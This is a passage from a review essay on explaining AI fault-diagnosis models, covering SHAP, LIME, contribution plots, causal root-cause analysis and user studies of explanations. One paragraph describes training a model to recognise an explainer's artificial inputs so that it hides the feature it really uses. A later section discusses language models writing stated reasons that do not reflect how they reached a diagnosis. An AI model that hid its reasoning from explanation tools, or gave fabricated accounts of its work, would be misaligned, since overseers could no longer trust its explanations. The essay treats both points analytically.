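Researchers also repeat an explanation several times, or add a little noise to the signals, to see whether the ranking holds. An engineer can't do much with a ranking that changes with every run. But a stable ranking can easily be wrong, as with the rule that always ranks the pedal first. And if a small change in the input changes how the model reaches its output, a faithful explanation should change too.

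The remaining check is to compare several explanation methods. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of faults in light aircraft, computes attributions with four methods for 30 samples of each fault. It takes the five highest-ranked sensors from each method and labels those on all four lists "high-confidence". It uses only samples that the model classified correctly, so it provides little evidence about explanations for wrong diagnoses. Agreement between methods also can't establish where a fault began, since every faithful method in the pedal example agrees on the throttle.

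This happened when Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*. They applied both methods to a recurrent network that diagnoses faults in the same simulated plant, this time with 53 variables. In one fault, the water that cools the reactor arrives at the wrong temperature. Both methods gave the highest scores to the reactor temperature, the cooling-water valve and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. All three are effects of the fault, including the valve, which had moved because the control system was correcting the temperature. The temperature of the incoming water isn't among the 53 variables.

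The two methods disagreed about a disturbance in the composition of one of the feeds. SHAP gave more weight to the compressor's work and the separator's cooling water, while Integrated Gradients gave more weight to the reactor's cooling. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because the variables it highlighted had moved further from normal. That is weak evidence, since an effect can easily be larger than its cause. When the plant lost its supply of one ingredient, both methods highlighted the valve that controls that supply, which is close to the cause.

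Other studies report that SHAP finds root causes, but some of the root causes they count as correct are effects of the fault. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) reports that SHAP ranked the true root-cause variable first for two faults in this plant. These variables were the temperature of a unit called the stripper for fault 10 and the temperature of the reactor for fault 11. But Gravanis and colleagues list fault 10 as a change in the temperature of a feed and fault 11 as the cooling-water fault just described, so both variables are the nearest measured effects. Similarly, for a sticking cooling valve, Zhuo and colleagues count both the valve and two temperatures it affects as root causes.

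### SHAP and LIME on six measures

*On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of explanation methods on vehicle data. The anomalies it covers are mostly cyberattacks, such as a car broadcasting a false position, so the results apply only indirectly to component faults.

Nazat and colleagues used two data sets, VeReMi and Sensor. VeReMi contains 993,834 samples from simulated traffic, a third of them anomalous, and the only inputs to the models are a car's position and speed in three dimensions. Sensor has 10,000 samples, half of them anomalous, and ten inputs, such as lane alignment, the time gap to the car in front and whether messages arrive in the right order. On each data set, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network, a nearest-neighbour model, a support vector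 machine and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers. They then explained all six models with SHAP and LIME.

The table summarises five of the six measures. The stability figures are averages over the six models.

| Measure | Data set | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removing the top four inputs and retraining (lower is better) | VeReMi | about 68% for all models | 67%, but 75% for the random forest |
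| Sparsity: how far a few inputs carry the explanation (higher is better) | VeReMi | 0.63–0.95 | 0.56–0.65 |
| | Sensor | 0.57–0.76 | 0.53–0.70 |
| Stability of the overall ranking between runs (1 is identical) | VeReMi | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| | Sensor | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Stability for a single sample | VeReMi | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| | Sensor | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Minutes to explain 3,000 samples from the random forest | Sensor | 1,327 | 6.5 |
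| Completeness for normal and anomalous samples | VeReMi | 80% and 90% | 90% and 90% |
| | Sensor | 100% and 90% | 100% and 80% |

Completeness is the share of samples whose label changed when the researchers altered the five highest-ranked inputs, although the study's pseudocode instead counts samples whose label stayed the same. VeReMi has only six inputs, so this test changes nearly all of them, and a poor ranking could still score well. The stability scores also look better than they are. On VeReMi, Nazat and colleagues compared lists of the top three inputs, and LIME scored 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected on average from two random lists of three out of six.

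LIME was usually much faster, though not always. For the neural network on 10,000 VeReMi samples, SHAP took 7 minutes and LIME 96.

The sixth measure was robustness to deliberate deception. SHAP and LIME both work by feeding a model artificial inputs. A dishonest developer can exploit this by training the model to recognise those inputs and use a harmless feature for them, while using the feature she wants to hide for real inputs. In tests on single samples, this fooled SHAP on both data sets and LIME on one. On the other, LIME ranked a different real feature first, which was also wrong. Over repeated tests, the hidden feature often still appeared in second or third place. Nobody is likely to attack a workshop's diagnostic tool in this way, but the result matters for honest models too, because it shows that a model's behaviour on artificial inputs can be a poor guide to its behaviour on real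 ones.

Nazat and colleagues award SHAP three points, for the removal test, sparsity and stability, and LIME two, for speed and robustness. Neither gets the point for completeness. These totals are hard to interpret, as one of the study's models shows. On VeReMi, the support vector machine had a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 67%, the share of normal samples. A model that called every car normal would get the same scores. Removing the support vector machine's top four inputs didn't change its accuracy. The researchers suggest that VeReMi may have too few inputs for the test to work, but a simpler reason is that the model was hardly using its inputs. SHAP's explanations of this model still got perfect stability and the highest sparsity score in the study, 0.95.

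None of the six measures checks whether the top-ranked input is the one that the attacker falsified.

### How a fault smears over healthy signals

Engineers in chemical plants faced this problem before SHAP existed. They often monitor a plant with principal component analysis (PCA), which learns a few patterns of how the signals normally rise and fall together. The software rebuilds each new measurement from those patterns and raises an alarm if the error is too large. A contribution plot then shows how much each signal added to the error.

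Suppose PCA has learned that the two pedal voltages always move together. The first sensor reads 0.6 volts above its average and the second is exactly at its average. The closest match in which both move together is 0.3 volts above average for each. The errors are therefore +0.3 and −0.3 volts, and their squares are equal, so the contribution plot shows equal contributions from both sensors. Engineers call this smearing. It differs from a propagated effect because the second signal hasn't changed, and its contribution comes only from the calculation.

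Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, analysed three ways of calculating contributions and found smearing in all of them. The smearing is worst between signals that are strongly correlated in healthy data. It also depends on how many patterns the engineer keeps, and they point out that people rarely consider this setting when they read the plot.

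Alcala and Qin's *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* introduces one of the three methods and proves that it correctly diagnoses a single large sensor fault, assuming all the other readings are at their averages. As Van den Kerkhof and colleagues explain, the proof counts a tied score as correct. In the pedal example, this method also gives both sensors the same score. Another method multiplies each error by the reading's distance from its average, and so attributes the fault only to the first sensor. But if the driver had pressed the pedal enough to change the first reading by 0.6 volts and the second sensor had failed to respond, the readings would be the same, and this method would attribute the fault to the healthy sensor.

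Van den Kerkhof and colleagues tested how often this matters by simulating six signals and adding faults to one or two of them, with 3,000 samples for each fault size. With one faulty sensor, two of the three methods reached 100% accuracy once the fault was large, but so did picking the reading furthest from its average. With two faulty sensors, comparing the readings with their averages beat all three methods overall. The method that splits the squared error, as in the pedal example, was right at most 7% of the time. The researchers recommend contribution plots only when engineers can give the PCA patterns a sound physical meaning.

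Explanations tend to overstate the contributions of healthy signals most when those signals are closely related to the faulty one. In a simulation with 15 variables, *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) placed a fault in variable 7. Alcala and Qin's method found it, but also gave high contributions to variables 1, 2, 6 and 10, which belong to the same group as variable 7. Limiting the explanation to fewer variables still left variable 10 with a contribution too large to ignore.

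SHAP can also smear credit onto healthy signals, though for a somewhat different reason. Zhuo and colleagues note that a fault classifier has to distinguish faults from each other as well as from a healthy state, so it treats signals associated with other faults as evidence against the fault it is scoring. Their example is a simple linear classifier in which each fault disturbs one signal. With three faults, the score for a given fault has a weight of 0.6 on its own signal and −0.2 on each of the other two. If the fault is five times the size of the normal noise, Integrated Gradients gives the faulty signal 3 units of credit and each healthy one about 0.16 on average, ignoring the sign. The healthy signals together get about a tenth as much credit as the faulty one, compared with two-thirds as much under a plain gradient.

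Zhuo and colleagues did not test SHAP, but their result for Integrated Gradients also applies to SHAP when the model is linear and the reference is the healthy average, because the two methods then give identical values. The result suggests that smearing is minor when the fault is large and the signals are independent. However, vehicle signals are far from independent, and nobody has proved a similar result for a deep network that takes them as input.

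Some evidence also favours SHAP. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, replaced each signal's raw error with a Shapley value that accounts for correlations between signals. In his examples, the Shapley values explained anomalies better than the raw errors did. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) applied SHAP to an autoencoder and found that it located root causes "surprisingly well" without any information about which signals affect which. In a test on synthetic data, it was the best of the four methods that work without this information. An engineer could reasonably use SHAP to choose which signals to inspect first, but not as the basis for ordering a part.

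### What the bearing networks had learned

Explanations are most convincing when researchers use them to find out that a model is bad. Two studies of bearings, the rings of steel balls that let a shaft turn, illustrate this. Both used laboratory rigs rather than vehicles.

When a ball in a bearing rolls over a crack, it makes a small impact. The impacts repeat at a rate that depends on the shaft's speed and the bearing's dimensions, and engineers look for that rate. Each impact also makes the machine ring at its resonant frequencies, which depend on how the machine is built and where the sensor is.

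Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, studied two networks at the bearing maker SKF. The networks received half-second recordings as pictures of frequency against time. They identified the location and size of the defect from 12 classes with 94.8% and 96.9% accuracy on a widely used data set from Case Western Reserve University. Grad-CAM heat maps suggested that the networks were responding to horizontal bands in the pictures, which are the machine's resonances.

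Besides examining heat maps, the researchers altered the pictures. They first replaced every row of each picture with its average, which erases the rhythm of the impacts but keeps the resonances, and the networks did almost as well as before. Then they gave every row the same energy, which keeps the rhythm but suppresses the resonances, and accuracy fell sharply. They got the same pattern with SKF's own recordings from another rig. On those recordings, the networks scored 84% and 88% overall, but neither recognised a single healthy bearing. In informal experiments, a network also classified random noise as a particular defect with high confidence.

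Liefstingh and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the test rig and would not work on another machine. That is probably right, but they didn't try another machine. They also note that a defect can shift the resonances, so the networks may have learned something real about the damage. Pictures with equalised rows look unlike anything in the training data, which could account for some of the collapse. Still, the heat maps gave the researchers a specific suspicion, which high accuracy alone would not have done, and they tested it by changing the input.

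Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), all affiliated with Siemens, quantified the same idea in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*. Their networks take raw vibration as input, so an ordinary attribution is a hard-to-read band of colour along 16,000 time steps. Engineers instead check the envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat. If a bearing's balls hit a crack 80 times a second, the spectrum should have peaks at 80 hertz and its multiples.

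The researchers added a calculation in front of each network that turns an envelope spectrum back into the original vibration. The network itself stays the same, but attribution methods can now score the frequencies that an engineer would check. The informative attribution share is the fraction of the total that falls on those frequencies:

$$\mathrm{IAS}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in I}|\phi_i(x)|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i(x)|}$$

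Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of frequency $i$, and $I$ contains the expected impact frequency and ten of its multiples, with a tolerance of 2%. If 30 of 100 units of attribution fall on those frequencies, the share is 0.3.

Decker and colleagues trained three networks on deliberately damaged bearings running at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). They then tested the networks on bearings that had worn out, first at the same speed and then at 900 rpm. They also included a simple rule that reports a fault when enough energy falls on the expected frequencies.

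| Model | Real faults found at the training speed | Real faults found at the new speed | Share of alarms that were right at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95.6% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| Recurrent network | 81.4% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Fully connected network | 63.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Engineer's rule | 75.1% | 84.4% | 65.7% |

All three networks had found more than 99% of the faults in the training data, so their training results did not reveal these differences. The attribution share, measured on faults that an engineer could also detect, ranked the networks in the same order as their performance on real damage, with the convolutional network highest and the fully connected one lowest. With only three networks, that order would occur by chance one time in six, so the result needs repeating with many more models. The rule found the most faults at the new speed, although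 the researchers had tuned its threshold separately on each data set.

A carmaker's engineers could do something similar by first listing the signals and relations that should matter for each fault, then measuring how much of the attribution falls on them. The method can't reveal much when nobody knows what the right evidence looks like, and a low score isn't always bad. In Decker and colleagues' tests, the networks also detected some faults that leave no clear trace in the envelope spectrum, and the attribution share in those cases was low for all of them.

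### Telling causes from symptoms

In *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, Li and Groth (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate whether a diagnosis separates causes from symptoms, not just whether its label is right. Two models can give the same correct label, one by following how the fault spreads and the other by relying on a quirk of the data. The paper is a position statement without experiments, but it usefully identifies weaknesses in the diagrams many newer systems use to represent how components affect one another. Components linked in a diagram of physical connections don't necessarily influence one another, and a diagram built from correlations may contain meaningless links.

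As a shortcut, many systems still treat the signal with the highest anomaly score as the root cause. *TeVAE* (2024) describes an earlier method that does this after scoring each signal separately. *TeVAE* adapts the method by using the scores from the moment the overall anomaly score first crosses the alarm threshold. This helps if the fault hasn't spread to other signals by then, but in a car the throttle follows the pedal within a fraction of a second, so a pedal fault may already have affected the throttle signal.

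Causal methods try to calculate what would have happened without the fault. In *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025), a root cause must have an abnormal value, and restoring that value to normal must make the problem disappear. In the pedal example, restoring $r$ to 10 brings $d$ back to 20 and clears the fault score, but restoring $d$ directly clears it too. To tell the two apart, the engineer needs to know that the pedal drives the throttle and that $d$ is still exactly twice $r$. The throttle is therefore responding correctly to a wrong input, so the fault began at the pedal. The same reasoning applies to the table of residuals for model-based diagnosis, where the throttle residual stays near zero when the pedal sensor is faulty.

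The method has trouble with several faults at once. To handle them, it assumes that no path of influence leading to the problem contains more than one root cause. It also has to avoid identifying too many signals as causes, because restoring the true cause along with a few signals that didn't cause the problem clears it just as well.

If nobody has drawn the diagram of influences, software can try to learn it from data. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) added a disturbance to one variable and checked whether the method identified that variable as the main cause, repeating each test 50 times. The method generally succeeded when the disturbance was at least as large as the average noise. When the disturbance was smaller, it tended to identify the wrong variable, so a slightly miscalibrated sensor would be hard for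 it to detect as the cause.

Some faults exist only in the measurement. A wrong pedal sensor reading in the recording doesn't affect the throttle unless the ECU acts on it, in which case the whole car responds. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* warns that confusing these two kinds of fault can lead people to "correct" a reading that was true, or to treat a bad sensor as a serious breakdown. For nuclear reactor signals, *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) uses a version of SHAP to judge whether somebody has falsified the data, then a separate correlation analysis to find which sensors are affected.

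### Does a written reason report how the model decided?

A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing likely text, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer, even if it reads that way. For example, the model could choose "pedal sensor" because that candidate came first in the prompt, then write about voltages because explanations of pedal faults usually mention them. Li and Groth distinguish between whether an explanation looks reasonable and whether it is true to the model's calculation, and consider the second insufficiently evaluated in fault diagnosis.

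Recent tests of language models mostly score the answer. *TraceBench* (2026) gives language-model agents recordings from simulated physical systems and a description of each system, then asks them to find the root cause. The researchers know the answer because they created the disturbance themselves. The score is a valuable measure of how often an agent finds the cause, but an agent could name the right cause and still make up its account of how it got there.

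The August study by Ouarrad and colleagues would be a good place to test whether a model's stated reasons show what it used, because the software ranks the possible fault locations and puts the ranking into the prompt. Researchers could move a wrong location to the top without changing the signal data. If the model switched to that location and its reason mentioned only the signals, the reason would have left out what changed the diagnosis. Researchers could also alter a number that the reason cites as decisive. If the diagnosis stayed the same however far they moved that number, the model probably hadn't relied on it. Both tests need only a few extra runs for each recording, but Ouarrad and colleagues score the location the model names and print the reasons only as examples.

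Even a faithful explanation would reflect any mistakes in the model's reasoning. If the model had picked the throttle because the throttle's deviation was the largest, a faithful explanation would show this reason, and the engineer could recognise it as a poor one.

### Scoring explanations against a known fault

Fault injection lets researchers score explanations because they know which signal they corrupted. They can record a drive without a fault, repeat it with the fault, and compute an attribution for the faulty run. The score is how often the attribution ranks the corrupted signal first. It means little unless it is compared with simpler ways of picking a signal. With 20 signals, random guessing would be right 5% of the time, and picking the signal that deviates most from the healthy run might do much better.

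*MATERO-RCA* (2026) shows how to create such pairs in a simulation of industrial equipment. It matches each faulty run with a fault-free run that has the same commands, starting conditions and random numbers, so the two differ only because of the fault. Some faults change only the recorded values, while others change the state of the machine, and the simulator then recalculates everything that depends on it. Researchers should report results for the two kinds separately, because almost any method can find a fault when only one recorded signal is wrong, and a fault that spreads is a harder test.

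Researchers who inject a fault know its root cause, but to score faithfulness they need to know what the model used. The simplest way is to build a model whose workings they know, such as the one that reads only $d$. Similarly, *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* generates artificial forecasting data in which only certain parts of the input influence the future, then checks whether explanations identify those parts. This test doesn't require removing any inputs, but a trained model may have learned to rely on something else.

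None of the vehicle studies described so far has scored attributions in this way. The study on ECU communication faults comes closest, since it compared its shortened message sequences with 100 marked faults. The 13 recordings that Ouarrad and colleagues used contain most of what such a test needs, including healthy phases, a known fault location and a matching healthy run.

An answer key also has to allow for causes that no signal records. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) compares methods on several data sets, including some from attacks on water-treatment and water-distribution test plants. In two of its scenarios, the manipulated component was missing from the signals the methods could choose from, so none could have named it. Nobody had recorded it in one case, and the researchers' filter had removed it in the other. The Clausthal group's 24-signal network has the same problem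 with every fault. In the 2026 paper's data on a rooftop air-conditioning unit, the fault had been active for about seven hours before the point at which the researchers count it as detected, so its effects had time to spread.

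## Do explanations help people diagnose faults more accurately?

A technician who receives a diagnosis with an explanation may do better than one who works alone, but the diagnosis could account for the whole difference. A fair test gives two groups the same diagnosis from the same model and shows the explanation to only one group. Researchers have run such tests with simulated vehicles, hydraulic parts, spacecraft and factory products, but apparently not yet with working technicians and real vehicles.

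### Vehicle faults in a driving simulation

The experiment closest to vehicles comes from a doctoral project finished at Mississippi State University in May 2026. Participants drove a simulated vehicle on a mission until it began to break down from a fault chosen in advance. A random forest helped them identify the fault. Some saw only its output, while others also saw an explanation as a graph, text or both. The project measured how accurately participants identified the fault, how confident and satisfied they were, and how quickly they finished the drive while keeping the vehicle healthy.

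The results are missing from the public record. The university's public abstract lists the measurements but not the outcomes, and the university at first restricted the full text to its own campus. This is unfortunate because the study is well designed. Everyone had help from the same kind of model, so any difference between the groups would be due to the explanations. The comparison of graphs with text would also help engineers choose between charts of attribution scores and written explanations like those the Clausthal group's language models produce. However, the task was for drivers to name faults in a simulator, so the findings may not apply to technicians who diagnose faults with tools such as a voltmeter.

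### Sensor readings from a hydraulic system

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, gave a maintenance task to 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto. In each of 48 trials, a student had to decide whether a valve, a pump or a cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or had failed. A decision aid gave an answer in every trial and was wrong in 8 of them.

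Each student completed 12 trials in each of four conditions. The aid gave its answer with no explanation, with feature weights (a chart of how much each of five sensor measurements had contributed), with decision rules (if-then statements with thresholds), or with both weights and rules.

The researchers designed the aid's wrong answers so that students could catch them by reading the explanations carefully. The students played consultants for a company with its own diagnostic rules. In four of the trials with wrong answers, the aid relied on a measurement that the rules did not allow. In the other four, it gave too much weight to a calculated reading so close to its threshold that noise could have pushed it across.

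The explanations made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Students were not significantly better at judging the component's state, following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. Their trust, workload, confidence and response time did not change significantly either. (The p-value printed for confidence, 0.66, does not match the test statistic beside it, which corresponds to about 0.06.)

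But this is weak evidence that explanations do nothing. With feature weights, the odds of judging the state correctly were 1.52 times as high as with no explanation. A student who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time, which would be a useful improvement in a workshop. If the weights really made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 6% of such experiments, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

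The result on wrong advice is even less certain, because each student saw only two wrong answers per condition. The odds of students rejecting a wrong answer were 1.43 times as high with feature weights, but the 95% range calculated from the published standard error is about 0.6 to 3.4. The weights could therefore have made students clearly worse at catching errors or much better.

The students may also have had little need for the explanations. The researchers had trained them to read five values, look up the matching probabilities in a table and average them, and the table was on the screen in every condition. A student who followed this procedure could reach the right answer without knowing how the aid worked out its answer. The decision rules also left out any measurement with a weight below 0.2, so they could hide some of the weighting errors. The researchers calculated the weights from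 engineering principles instead of extracting them from the model, so the experiment did not test SHAP or any other attribution method.

### Spacecraft anomalies

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, got a more favourable result from 30 people who diagnosed anomalies with the help of an AI agent. They assigned each person to an agent of high, medium or low accuracy, and everybody completed one session with explanations and one without. The task was very probably spacecraft maintenance, since the same researchers' follow-up experiment uses simulated spacecraft anomalies.

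People performed better in the sessions with explanations, on a measure that combined how many anomalies they diagnosed correctly and how long they took. They also reported more trust in the agent, more confidence in their answers and a better grasp of the situation.

The agent's accuracy significantly affected performance, workload and confidence, but not trust, whereas its explanations did increase trust. This contrast would be worrying if it held up, but the test of accuracy was less sensitive than the test of explanations. Each person was tested with and without explanations, while accuracy was compared across three separate groups of about ten people. In groups that small, personal differences in how readily people trust a machine could easily hide an effect.

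The follow-up, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared two levels of explanation from an agent called Daphne. The basic version described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, while the advanced version gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced version helped most in those cases, which is also when a technician would most want help. But because it added numbers and justifications together, the benefit may have come from the numbers alone. A probability for each candidate fault is much easier to provide than a faithful account of a neural network's reasoning.

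### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, also did better with explanations. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to inspect images of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The workers had 13.8 years of experience on average and about ten seconds for each image. They all saw a quality score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 suggested a defect. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map that marked where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

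Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of good boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI without a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

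Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. Those who also saw the heat map did slightly better than the AI and were no slower than the other workers. The AI's figures imply that it got only five of the 200 images wrong (two missed defects and three false alarms). The last row of the table is therefore based on five images, which can't have been very hard, since workers without the heat map overruled the AI on most of them.

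Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Radiologists who saw heat maps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those without them. Both groups caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

Radiologists with heat maps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 57.7% for those without, which is the opposite of the pattern among the factory workers. Senoner and colleagues don't report whether this difference is statistically significant. Their discussion says that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but that is true only of the factory workers.

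### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In these two experiments, the heat maps came from a real AI, so the researchers could not control which areas were highlighted. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated the AI and placed the highlights by hand. Volunteers at a German university had five seconds to decide whether an image of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars included a faulty bar. They first saw a message stating whether the AI had found a fault. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

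Müller and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 30 people each time. The second run used only the hardest kind of fault, a small fracture, against an evenly lit background. These are the error rates from that run:

| Situation | Share of trials | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds the fault and the box marks it | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI is right that there is a fault, but the box marks an intact bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
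| AI misses the fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| AI correctly reports no fault | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| AI reports a fault in an intact mould | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Across all trials, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most were in the right place. When a box was in the wrong place, people did worse than with no box, even though the AI's verdict of "faulty" was correct.

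Eye tracking showed why. When the box was misplaced, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Many seem to have checked the marked bar, found it intact and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. The effect varied a lot from person to person, and few people stopped searching altogether.

Correct boxes prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds, and misplaced boxes caused about 25. If people kept reacting in the same way, boxes would reduce errors on these moulds overall as long as no more than about 55% of the boxes were misplaced. People would probably stop looking at the boxes before that many were wrong. Attribution methods can be poor at locating faults. On the simulated chemical plant, for instance, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ranked the root causes below the other variables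 more often than not.

In an experiment with 136 people, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) also found that imperfect explanations affect how people rely on an AI and how well they perform with it.

### The average over many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The studies cover many kinds of classification task, and fault diagnosis is only a small part of this literature. Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

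Most of the benefit of explained AI advice came from the advice itself. People given explained advice scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no AI, but only 0.09 higher than people given the same kind of advice without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

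Even the average of 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger differences. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The difference was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Haag cites, covered only nine articles and also found a small, non-significant effect.

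The type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies. Explanations based on feature scores averaged 0.11, those based on similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these averages were too uncertain to rank. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type.

By the same measure, the effect was about 1.0 in the Siemens factory, based on the study's published statistics, and about 0.5 among the radiologists. The factory effect is more than ten times the average. It could still be right, because Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and tested experienced workers on their normal task. But a carmaker shouldn't expect the same gain without a reason to think its own task is similar.

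Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next. The Toronto, spacecraft and chocolate experiments all have this design, so they are not part of the average and provide separate evidence.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | People | How often the AI was wrong | What the explanation showed | Effect on accuracy |
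|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajabiyazdi and colleagues | 24 engineering students | 17% of answers | Weights or rules for sensor readings | No significant difference |
| Dutta and colleagues (2025) | 30 people | Three levels | Reasons for a recommendation | Better performance |
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | 48 factory workers | 2.5% of images | Location of the suspected defect | Up 7.7 percentage points |
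| Senoner and colleagues, chest X-rays | 113 radiologists | 10% of images | Location of the suspected lesion | Up 4.7 percentage points |
| Müller and colleagues, second run | 30 volunteers | 20% of verdicts, plus 10% misplaced boxes | Location of the suspected fault | Errors down from 24.3% to 12.5% |

In this small set of studies, the best predictor of whether an explanation helps is whether a person can check it directly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help unless they let people verify the AI's advice. A heat map on a circuit board lets a worker look at the marked spot and see that a component is missing. A weight of 0.3 on a pressure reading is harder to use. The Toronto students could check whether the reading was within the company's limits, but they still had to work out the state of the pump from the five values.

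The AI's error rate matters because explanations can raise accuracy in two ways. People may follow correct advice more often, or they may reject wrong advice more often. When there are only two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

$$A = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

Here $a$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, $p$ is how often the person follows correct advice, and $q$ is how often the person rejects wrong advice. In the Siemens factory, $a$ was 0.975. Heat maps raised $p$ from 0.935 to 0.986 and $q$ from 0.864 to 0.969, so $A$ rose from 93.3% to 98.6%. Rejecting wrong advice more often contributed only 0.3 percentage points of that gain of about 5.2. Among the radiologists, following correct advice more often added 8.7 points to $A$, while rejecting wrong advice less often reduced it by 0.7.

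Explanations can raise accuracy without making people any better at telling right advice from wrong. If there are two possible answers and the AI is right more than half the time, anything that makes people follow it more often, regardless of whether it is right, will help. Senoner and colleagues did not tell the workers or the radiologists how accurate the AI was, and a third group that knew its accuracy but saw no heat maps would have been a useful addition. If the factory workers in that group had followed the AI's score every time, they would have reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, almost the same as the workers with heat maps.

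Expertise does not consistently change how much explanations help. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people recruited online, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the factory workers. Spotting a missing component at a marked location evidently takes little training, far less than diagnosing a skin disease. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment in which lay people and primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases. The explanations included heat maps, similar images and text from a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The lay people became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI, and they believed the written explanations whether or not they were right.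 Wrong advice did not mislead the doctors in the same way.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. An experiment with 24 or 30 people can miss a moderate benefit, and when it does detect one, the estimate tends to be too large. The Toronto and spacecraft results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, since both would be compatible with a modest benefit from explanations.

### What carries over to a workshop or a test bench

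The factory result should apply best to visual inspection, such as looking for cracked connectors or bad solder joints on an ECU. It may also apply to a test engineer looking at recordings, if the explanation marks something she can verify in the plot. For example, it could mark the two seconds in which the gap between the pedal voltages fell to 0.2 volts, since she can see the gap and knows what it should be.

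It is much less likely to apply to a ranking like the one from the Clausthal group's 24-signal network, which directs the engineer to signals, such as engine power, that many different faults would affect.

A misleading explanation might do more harm in a car than it did in the chocolate experiment. There, a person who checked a misplaced box found an intact bar, which was a sign that something was wrong. But if an attribution points to the throttle when the pedal sensor is faulty, a technician who checks the throttle will find it too far open, which would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. None of these experiments tested explanations that pointed to a real symptom of a fault elsewhere, although the earlier results on attributions suggest that such explanations would be common in vehicles.

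Time pressure, however, probably worsened the effect of misplaced boxes. The volunteers had five seconds per image, while a technician can spend an hour on a car and take new measurements, and may learn within a day whether the repair worked.

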